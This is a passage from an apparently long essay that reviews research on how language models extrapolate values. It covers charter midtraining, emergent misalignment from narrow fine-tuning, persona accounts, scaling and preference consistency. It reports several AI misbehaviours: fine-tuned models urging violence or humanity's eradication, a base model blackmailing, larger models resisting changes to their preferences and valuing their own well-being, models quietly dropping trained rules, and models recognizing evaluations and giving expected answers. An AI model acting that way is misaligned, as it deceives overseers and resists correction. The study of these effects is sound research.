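The first column is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a prior can determine which values a model adopts when feedback leaves the choice open. With the same examples, the share of charter choices ranged from 5% to 90% depending on the documents. With 164 examples favoring profit, charter documents raised that share by only 8 points over unrelated text, down from 53. Increasing the charter documents to a billion tokens raised the share only from 13% to 17%. The profit documents kept more of their effect when the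 examples opposed them, and the model trained on them still followed the charter 39 points less often than the control.

I find the switch less surprising than Baines and colleagues do. Once the 164 examples are included, the profit rule fits all the fine-tuning data and the charter fits only 98% of it. A learner that followed Bayes' rule would also switch, unless it had good reason to expect errors in the data. But human feedback contains errors. If raters preferred flattery in 2% of their comparisons, a prior of this strength might not preserve the intended values. Another version of the experiment is more troubling. Most of the effect of midtraining disappeared when 10% of the examples favored the charter and 10% favored profit, even though these examples together favored neither rule.

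Talking to the models wouldn't have revealed the change. The charter-trained model that had seen the 164 examples answered questions about the charter about as well as the one that hadn't, and was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. But it no longer acted on the charter when choosing crews. It had also begun to follow the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive.

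### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

The charter has seven rules that can decide which crew is chosen. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, even when choosing by profit would have meant a different crew. The documents covered all seven rules, but only five decided the outcome in any of the examples. This is close to what developers hope for from a published constitution, since they can explain all of it but demonstrate only part of it.

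Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the charter documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The prior therefore extended the feedback in the intended direction, but not reliably.

Much of the benefit came from worked examples in the documents. About half the documents applied the charter's rules to a particular case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. In another test, on a 12-billion-parameter model with ambiguous fine-tuning, charter choices rose from 22% to 65% with the full set of documents, but only to 37% with general descriptions alone. This is a problem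 for cases like the desire-editing procedure, where developers may be able to state a principle but not write an agreed solution.

A second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4, gave a worse result. Documents described eight unusual rules, and fine-tuning demonstrated four of them. The largest model used the other four in 75% of the test problems designed for them before fine-tuning, but in only 50% after 1,024 fine-tuning examples. The model may have learned to avoid those rules because it saw many programs that never used them, though the experiment doesn't establish that cause.

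The method of later training also mattered. Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the full results table, the charter-trained version followed the charter in 40% of cases after supervised training and the control in 20%, but the main text gives a gain of 34 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, the charter documents helped moderately, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced that benefit. The charter-trained model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

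Most of these results come from a single training run in an invented setting. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading developers have better methods than those the researchers could copy from public sources. The experiments show that midtraining can fail under fairly mild conditions, but they don't measure how often it fails in commercial training.

### Unrelated training and side effects

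The effect of documents can also fade without any contrary feedback. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose animal welfare because ordinary safety training largely ignores it, which makes the effect of added text easier to see. They trained Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 documents that associated being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and compassionate answers. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

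The comparison is uneven, because the document version learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the other version from about 190,000. The researchers also added the documents to a model that had already been through instruction training, which can cause side effects. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that adding documents at this stage made models less consistent in their preferences and more willing to treat invented things as real. One such model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The damage was smaller when they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished model, a method called grafting. Some measured changes in values may therefore reflect general damage as well as the intended effect of the documents.

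### Values that nobody put there on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers wrote or selected the text to produce a particular difference. Christian and colleagues instead studied differences between existing models. They tested 10 public reward models with 54 prompts that asked, in different ways, for the best or worst thing in one word. Relatively high scores went to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", in the reward models built on Llama, and to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", in those built on Gemma. The base models' word probabilities showed the same pattern before any instruction training.

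The reward models differed in many other ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest early in training. With 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed over about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, most of the gap disappeared, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. An outside group's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the group used a training method designed to preserve more of the original network.

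The 100,000 comparisons only narrowed one difference, while the 164 examples reversed another, probably because the examples were more relevant to the choice being tested. Each of the 164 required a choice between the charter and profit, whereas few comparisons in a general dataset are likely to ask people to rank freedom against love. If relevance is the reason, the effect of feedback on a given choice depends more on how much of it bears on that choice than on the total amount. Ordinary feedback barely bears on the would-be novelist's case, so an inherited preference for freedom or for close relationships could influence the advice she gets. However, single-word answers are only weak evidence about such advice.

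### Who made the outcome the intended one

The midtraining experiments support a limited version of the hopeful position. A suitable prior can lead a model to extend ambiguous feedback as its designers intended, although a small amount of contrary feedback can undo this. But the designers chose a value and then wrote documents that favored it. The same method worked whether the documents favored affordability or American culture, and whether they favored the charter or profit. Its success therefore doesn't show that pretraining favors good values, or that ordinary human text alone would have led to the intended result.

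The control conditions are better evidence about ordinary text, and their results are not encouraging. Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 40 to 45% of the questions from Tice and colleagues. The Claude base model trained without the added documents blackmailed in 65% of tests after generic fine-tuning. These figures overstate how often ordinary pretraining leads to bad verdicts, because the researchers chose situations with a strong incentive to misbehave. The charter experiment provides little evidence on this point, since the control model had no access to the charter's rules.

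A developer could write documents explaining that an adviser should respect what a person wants before a procedure changes her desires. A model trained on them might well tell the novelist to refuse, and it might apply the same principle to a drug or a brain implant that the documents never mentioned. But the developer would already have answered the hard question about her case. The documents would help with value extrapolation only where the model applied the principle correctly to cases the developer hadn't considered. In the nearest measurement, which covered the two undemonstrated charter rules, the better of the two models chose correctly 53% of the time. Its documents had included worked examples of both rules.

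## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

In the charter experiments, fine-tuning often failed to teach rules that its examples didn't demonstrate. But other fine-tuning changes a model's answers on subjects its examples don't cover. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad output, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, sometimes gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

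Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that nobody had asked for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for the eradication of humanity. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material.

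The training data fit at least two rules. The narrow rule is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, and the broad rule is to behave badly in general. Nothing in the data favors the broad rule, yet training often moves a model toward it. *Follow the Gradient* summarizes earlier work suggesting that this happens because the broad rule is more stable than the narrow one, has a lower training loss (the error that training reduces), and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

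### What affects how far it spreads

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a model that took a different path through training would learn the narrow rule instead. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which vary the size of the weight adjustments during training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fit the training data better and behaved better on other questions. On the original set of 24 questions, the largest such gap in behavior was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 to 320 questions, it was about 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the larger gap was probably due to chance.

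In most combinations of model and data, broad misalignment grew as training loss fell. A developer who trains harder on a narrow task may therefore get more of the unwanted behavior elsewhere. But the training schedules may all have led to the same region of weights, and more drastic changes might still produce the narrow rule.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning. A simple formula based on this activity explained 20 to 50% of the variation in the models' later scores. This was true even of activity in the base model, so pretraining partly determines which questions are affected. The training examples also matter, because different datasets affected different questions.

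Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a closer relationship in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 user prompts were from the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the examples drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Content written as code produced roughly half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice.

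Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's topic from its task. They trained models on bad answers for one combination of topic and task, such as medical tutoring, and tested them on others. Misalignment spread easily from medicine to finance or sports when the task stayed the same, but less easily from tutoring to summarizing or critique.

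They then built an artificial world to find out why some tasks spread misalignment further. They pretrained a small model on sequences of invented steps, where every task had two coherent answers, such as the last step or the first. The researchers arbitrarily called one answer aligned and trained the model to prefer it, then trained it to prefer the other answer for one task in one domain. This reversal spread further to other domains when the model had learned the task well. The relationship weakened but remained after they controlled for how fully the model had adopted the reversed answer in the training domain.

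This comparison covers only six tasks, and the researchers showed the pattern only in the artificial world. It is still informative because that world contains no people or harmful content. Well-learned tasks may rely on computations that many domains share, so changing a computation in one domain changes it in the others. If so, some of the spread doesn't depend on anything specific to good and bad conduct.

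### How solid the effect is

Some evidence that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse turned out to depend on answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and training it on safe advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on risky advice could make the model misbehave again. They reproduced emergent misalignment and don't deny that it exists. Their main test used only eight questions and one model.

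Another doubt is whether fine-tuning makes models misbehave or simply makes them less competent. A model that gives a false answer may no longer know the true one. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight models on 13 datasets and measured capability separately. They scored eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior they calculated

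shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. The table gives the average shift and the change in capability on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift toward misbehavior | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
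| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Ministral's behavior may have shifted partly because the model became less capable, but several models misbehaved more without losing capability. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. The result for Qwen3.8 may not show resistance, because the fine-tuning method could adjust only part of that model's unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

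The misbehavior took different forms. Many earlier studies gave each model a single misalignment rate based on eight questions. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, their largest difference in any one behavior was typically 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which a developer relying on the single rate would have missed.

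### Characters learned in pretraining

The persona account attributes the breadth of the effect to what models learn from human text. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argues that predicting text teaches a model to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

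Bayes' rule can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a conscientious assistant over a malicious one, and the malicious one is three times as likely to slip a security flaw into someone's program. Seven such examples multiply the odds of malice by 3^7, or 2,187, which makes the malicious character about twice as likely as the conscientious one. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds would stay at about 1,000 to 1. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment.

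The examples fit a character who is conscientious about everything except code as well as they fit the malicious one. The account therefore predicts a broad change only if such people are less common in the training text than people who behave badly in general. That is plausible, but it is an assumption of the calculation.

The account also covers changes unrelated to malice. Models trained to use archaic bird names later gave 38 as the number of U.S. states, as if the assistant lived in the nineteenth century. A character from that period would explain this answer, but a list of bad behaviors would not.

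OpenAI's version rests on measurements inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers broke the model's activity into thousands of features and strengthened them one at a time. The feature that pushed the original model most strongly toward misalignment was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving the assistant a new character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control character traits. These experiments show that such features can cause misbehavior, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a model's answers and a villain's.

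Li, Dai and colleagues object that fine-tuned models don't behave like models playing an evil character. When they told models to act evil, the harmfulness of the answers was, on average, almost unrelated to distance from the fine-tuning data (−0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning), though the figure ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning completely switches a model's character. It is weaker evidence against a partial switch, because a prompt applies to the whole conversation, while training gives evidence about only certain situations.

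Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a single "evil" feature. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the pattern of activity linked to its own misalignment cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the pattern taken from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. The persona account can allow for several bad characters, such as a careless doctor and a saboteur, which would fit the varied behavior that Domingues and colleagues found. But it predicts less about any particular dataset as it allows more characters. Marks and colleagues themselves say they are unsure how complete the account is.

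### Whether good conduct spreads as well

Optimists see the breadth of emergent misalignment as good news. They argue that a model that becomes cruel after training on insecure code must connect the two, much as people do when they call both wrong. If the model has such a broad concept of good and bad conduct, training it on good examples should make it behave well just as easily, including in cases the examples didn't cover.

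In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers about either harassment or illegal acts. On a general test, every copy's rate of harmful answers fell by at least about 56 percentage points. The copies also improved on a category that the researchers had removed from the safety examples, either weapons or misinformation.

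So good behavior can spread from narrow examples. But the test consisted of harmful requests, so a model could do well on it by refusing whatever sounds harmful, without any wider concept of good conduct. That rule doesn't help an adviser answer the would-be novelist, whose question isn't harmful.

Askin and colleagues found that good behavior spread even more readily than bad. Training a misaligned model on good answers from almost any task or topic brought misalignment close to zero, whereas bad answers had spread mainly within a task. They suggest this may be because the models had already received extensive safety training. The good examples may have restored earlier behavior instead of extending a new value, so the same training might do less for a value the model had never learned. Rao and colleagues' results are also a reason to match the length of good and bad answers before comparing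 how fast each kind spreads.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to the same chemistry questions. Both made the models more misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Part of the effect may therefore come from models forgetting earlier safety training. That would put good behavior at a disadvantage, because almost any later training can weaken it. The stories about well-behaved AI systems described earlier didn't prevent broad misalignment. Tice and colleagues found it in all four of their pretrained models after each of three kinds of narrow fine-tuning.

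### Breadth that nobody chose

Pessimists emphasize that nobody intended these results. Li, Dai and colleagues note that Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Researchers later succeeded in predicting which prompts it affects, which weakens the claim that such generalization is unforeseeable. But they already knew what to look for, and they were predicting how harmfully a model that has learned to do harm will respond to a given prompt. Their predictions don't show how to foresee an entirely new kind of generalization.

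Inspecting the training data may not be enough to prevent these broad changes. Askin and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to misbehave, had it answer ordinary prompts, and used another model to filter out harmful answers. They then took a "student" model with the same starting weights as the teacher and trained it on the remaining answers. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the student gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Good behavior can transfer in the same way. Training misaligned students on an aligned teacher's answers brought them close to their original state. In both cases, the teacher's values affected the student in ways that the teacher's answers didn't reveal.

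I think the results partly support the optimists. The models' bad conduct spread to other behavior that people also recognize as bad, so the models do represent something like a shared concept of badness. But the results also support the pessimists' doubts about control, because choosing the training examples doesn't determine how far the model generalizes from them or which version of the lesson it learns.

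Fine-tuning on safe answers can also change a model's moral outlook, depending on the principles behind those answers. Del Pinal and colleagues had a model write safe answers under four constitutions, based on consequences, on duties and respect for persons, on virtues such as honesty, and on serving and deferring to humans. Training on each set of answers made models safer. But models trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, while those trained on duty-based answers did the opposite. The results for deference were less clear.

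If these outlooks carry over to advice, a consequentialist model might recommend the desire-editing procedure because it would make the novelist happier. A duty-based model might advise against it because it removes her own aims. Examples that people chose with only harassment in mind could then influence the advice she gets.

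## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

Most of the experiments described so far used models much smaller than the ones companies deploy. If value extrapolation improves as models grow, the failures in those experiments may be temporary. Improvement could mean answering more out-of-distribution questions correctly, making judgments and mistakes more like a person's, or reaching the intended verdict more often, and a larger model might improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

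### Unfamiliar images

Researchers can compare human and machine vision directly by showing people and networks the same pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. The amount of training data had the biggest effect. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did far better than those trained on about one million.

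Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal errors, so the researchers also checked whether people and networks got the same images wrong:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here agreement means that both are right or both are wrong about an image. Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of images right. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, that is 16 points above chance out of a possible 32, so their error consistency is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. On this measure a substantial gap remained between networks and people, while networks of quite different designs tended to make the same errors. More training data narrowed the gap on some sets of images but not others.

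Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that more accurate networks have become worse models of primate vision. They measured how well a network's activity predicts the activity of neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that recognizes objects. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and got worse as accuracy rose further. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy predicted the neurons no better than one from 2019. They also had people highlight the parts of photographs that helped them recognize an object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other parts, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

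Linsley and colleagues acknowledge many earlier findings that networks' decisions, and even their patterns of error, became more like people's as accuracy rose. That trend and the divergence can both be real, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Training networks to use the regions people had highlighted made them predict neural activity better and make more human-like decisions, so the divergence isn't inevitable. But among the more accurate networks, neither the number of parameters nor the variety of training data explained which ones predicted neural activity best, so more of the same training may not be enough to correct the divergence.

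### Tasks on which larger language models did worse

Language models usually get better at a task as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports the opposite trend, called inverse scaling, on 11 datasets from a public contest and suggests four causes. Models may repeat memorized text instead of following instructions, imitate undesirable patterns in their training text, solve an easier task than the one in the prompt, or draw the wrong lesson from correct examples.

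*Agentic Large Language Models* describes hindsight neglect, a task that involves the last of these. The prompt gives examples of bets and says whether each was worth taking. Every bet with good odds wins and every bet with bad odds loses, so the examples fit both "judge the bet by its odds" and "judge the bet by how it turned out". The model then has to judge a bet on which the two rules disagree, such as one with bad odds that won. Larger models did worse at this than smaller ones. The design is the same as in the coin and grammar experiments, except that the ambiguous examples are in the prompt instead of the training data.

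*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models on the contest's tasks and found that performance on six of the 11 eventually improved again as size increased. With one demonstration in the prompt, every task showed either this U-shaped curve or a flat one. McKenzie also mentions the opposite pattern, in which early improvement turns into decline, so an encouraging trend among small models is no more reliable than a discouraging one.

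Inverse scaling still occurs on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, in four model families. On these problems, Llama models with 70 to 405 billion parameters scored 41 to 54%, while smaller ones scored 48 to 68%. The paper calls the effect very large, but it measured the effect on problems selected for showing a decline, which exaggerates the average. These problems made up only about 4 to 11% of each benchmark.

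According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), several earlier studies found that larger models gave more false or socially biased answers. This may be partly because larger models predict human writing more accurately, including its popular misconceptions, which makes their answers worse.

### Strong models with weaker teachers

As models grow, they may also come to know more than the people who rate their answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, studied an analogous case in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right if trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 70% right after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. Such a result would let developers hope that a capable model would learn what its raters meant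 and not copy their mistakes.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account, supported by experiments on language models. For one class of problems, and under certain assumptions, it proves a bound of this form:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

A student that copies its teacher perfectly has zero disagreement with it, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. The main limits are generally the teacher's quality and what training rewards. According to the paper, training the student for too long can also make it fit the teacher's errors.

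A more capable student may also be better at learning its teacher's consistent errors, as with systems that learn to simulate their judge. Researchers can measure how much of the performance gap the student recovers only where they have correct labels.

### Preferences that become more consistent

In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025), the researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ²:

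P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models' utilities were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text causes this, as it may also cause representations to converge.

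Some of these preferences were clearly unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed, but also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

The life-for-life figures are sensitive to small errors because the researchers calculated them from logarithmic curves. For each group they fitted U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. If two groups both have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is ten to one, since ln(10) is about 2.3. Changing that difference by 0.7 doubles or halves the rate.

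The result also depends on how the question is worded. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying what would happen to the people in the other option. One reader reran the test on GPT-4o and got a rate of about six American lives to one Japanese life. When the reader added that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to about 1.7. The bias was in the same direction, but the original figure greatly overstated how many lives the model would trade when the deaths were explicit.

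### Harder tests of consistency

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven steps. A ladder might run from a clinic that opens one morning a week to one that never closes. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version of the outcome less often than a worse one. They also asked the models to compare the steps of a ladder with one another. The table gives results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

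| Version | Ordered the steps correctly, without reasoning | Passed against unrelated outcomes, without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 99.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest version was best at ordering the steps but not the most consistent in using that order. This is some of the clearest evidence that models can get better at knowing which outcomes are better without their choices changing to match. Giving models time to reason helped more than making them larger. Even with reasoning, the models tested passed only about 40% of comparisons involving religion or personal freedom, compared with 89% of those about life and species. The would-be novelist's question about the desire-editing procedure is closer to the comparisons about personal freedom.

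The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because a single small dip makes a model fail a comparison even if its choices follow the ladder closely overall. A model that gives the same answer at every step passes, because its choices never dip. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest pass rate and noticeably flat average choices across the steps. These results therefore weaken the claim that consistency grows with scale, but they don't establish that it declines.

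A different kind of test gives the claim some support. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some weak models mostly picked the option in a certain position, which creates cycles when the order is random. Without the six models most prone to this, the correlation was −0.60, though the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For occupational tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

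The content of the models' preferences may matter more than their consistency. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is responsible. They had no base models to test this with, but the pattern is closer to what raters would approve of than to what people would endorse on reflection.

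Researchers also disagree about whether a model has a single ranking. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it prefers A to C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model it tested violated this condition on every dataset, more than noise would explain. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used a looser test of whether choices follow a single order. GPT-5.2 passed on 10 of 12 sets of moral choices, and no model passed on all 12. That paper found little evidence that models switch between several consistent rankings.

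Stated preferences may also have little effect on how well models perform tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), none of the models reliably did better work when the prompt promised an outcome they had said they preferred. This is reassuring about the risk of models pursuing odd preferences of their own, but less so about advice, where stating a preference is itself the action. Consistency alone also isn't evidence that a model has the intended values, since a model that always maximized reported pleasure would be perfectly consistent.

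### Systematic and random errors

If larger models still make mistakes, it matters whether they make the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Its average squared error is 0.10, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so 90% of the error comes from variance. If it is right only 10% of the time, the error is 0.90, and 10% of that comes from variance.

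The variance here comes from repeated answers by one trained model, whereas the seed studies compared separately trained models. So if only some training runs learn a wrong rule, that rule would count as bias in each model that learned it.

Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had a mixed effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to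 reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance is weak evidence of how advanced AI will fail. By this measure, a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance is very incoherent even though it almost never fails, and a rock is perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion.

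Models reason longest about the hardest questions, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were still less consistent, though similarly accurate. But a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced inconsistency in all but one, which suggests that length itself isn't the cause.

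The paper's most relevant point for value extrapolation is its caveat that the tasks had well-specified goals. If the training objective differs from what developers intended, the researchers expect that difference to account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable. Approval, as a training objective, differs from the intended values in this way. If the novelist asked a model for advice ten times, she could average out erratic answers, but not a consistent preference for whatever makes her report being happy.

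### What else changes with size

Larger models usually also get more pretraining text and more training afterwards, so differences that seem to come from size may come from one of these instead. In the vision experiments, the amount of data mattered more than the architecture. The 20 models that chose between tasks came from ten companies, and only some reasoned before answering. Developers also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation). Ajayi and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the standard version, though they didn't test the idea. The midtraining experiments included models of several sizes, which also differed in other ways.

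More capable models may also be better at recognizing tests. A model that recognizes a test of its values can give the answer it expects the testers to want, so larger models' better scores could partly reflect better recognition. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognize evaluations, but they think their own results are less vulnerable to this problem because the choices between tasks in their study had no obvious right answer. Tests of honesty or harmlessness usually have one.

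The comparisons therefore support the claim that larger models know more about what people want. They give weaker evidence about whether larger models act on that knowledge in unfamiliar cases. Testing this would require models of several sizes trained on the same text and feedback, with several seeds at each size. The feedback would have to fit two rules equally well, as in the experiment with the sea-trading clerk, and the test would have to look like ordinary work.

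## Pretraining text as a pull toward present-day moral opinion

Larger models may know more about what people want, but they learn it from much the same text as smaller ones. When feedback doesn't cover a moral question, a model falls back on the answers that this text makes likely, and most of the text is recent. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English books, parliamentary debates and court records from 1700 to 1913, less than 1% of the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3. A model's default verdicts will therefore tend toward opinions common among recent writers, especially writers from populations that produce far more of the available text than others.

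### Votes from text and votes from raters

A small calculation shows how strong this pull could be. Suppose the training text leads a model to expect that 90% of people would call eating meat acceptable, and suppose the text counts for as much as a poll of 1,000 people. The model then starts with 900 votes for and 100 against, and each relevant comparison adds one vote:

new estimate = (900 + new votes for) / (1,000 + all new votes)

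Ten comparisons in which raters condemn eating meat lower the estimate from 90% to 900/1,010, or about 89.1%. Lowering it to 50% would take 800 such comparisons. If the text counted for only ten votes, nine for and one against, the same ten comparisons would lower the estimate to 9/20, or 45%.

The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't work by counting votes. In the experiment with the sea-trading clerk, 164 examples overcame most of the effect of 190 million tokens of added documents, so a prior can be weaker than the amount of text behind it suggests. Estimating public opinion is also different from making a moral judgment.

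### Giving models the pollsters' questions

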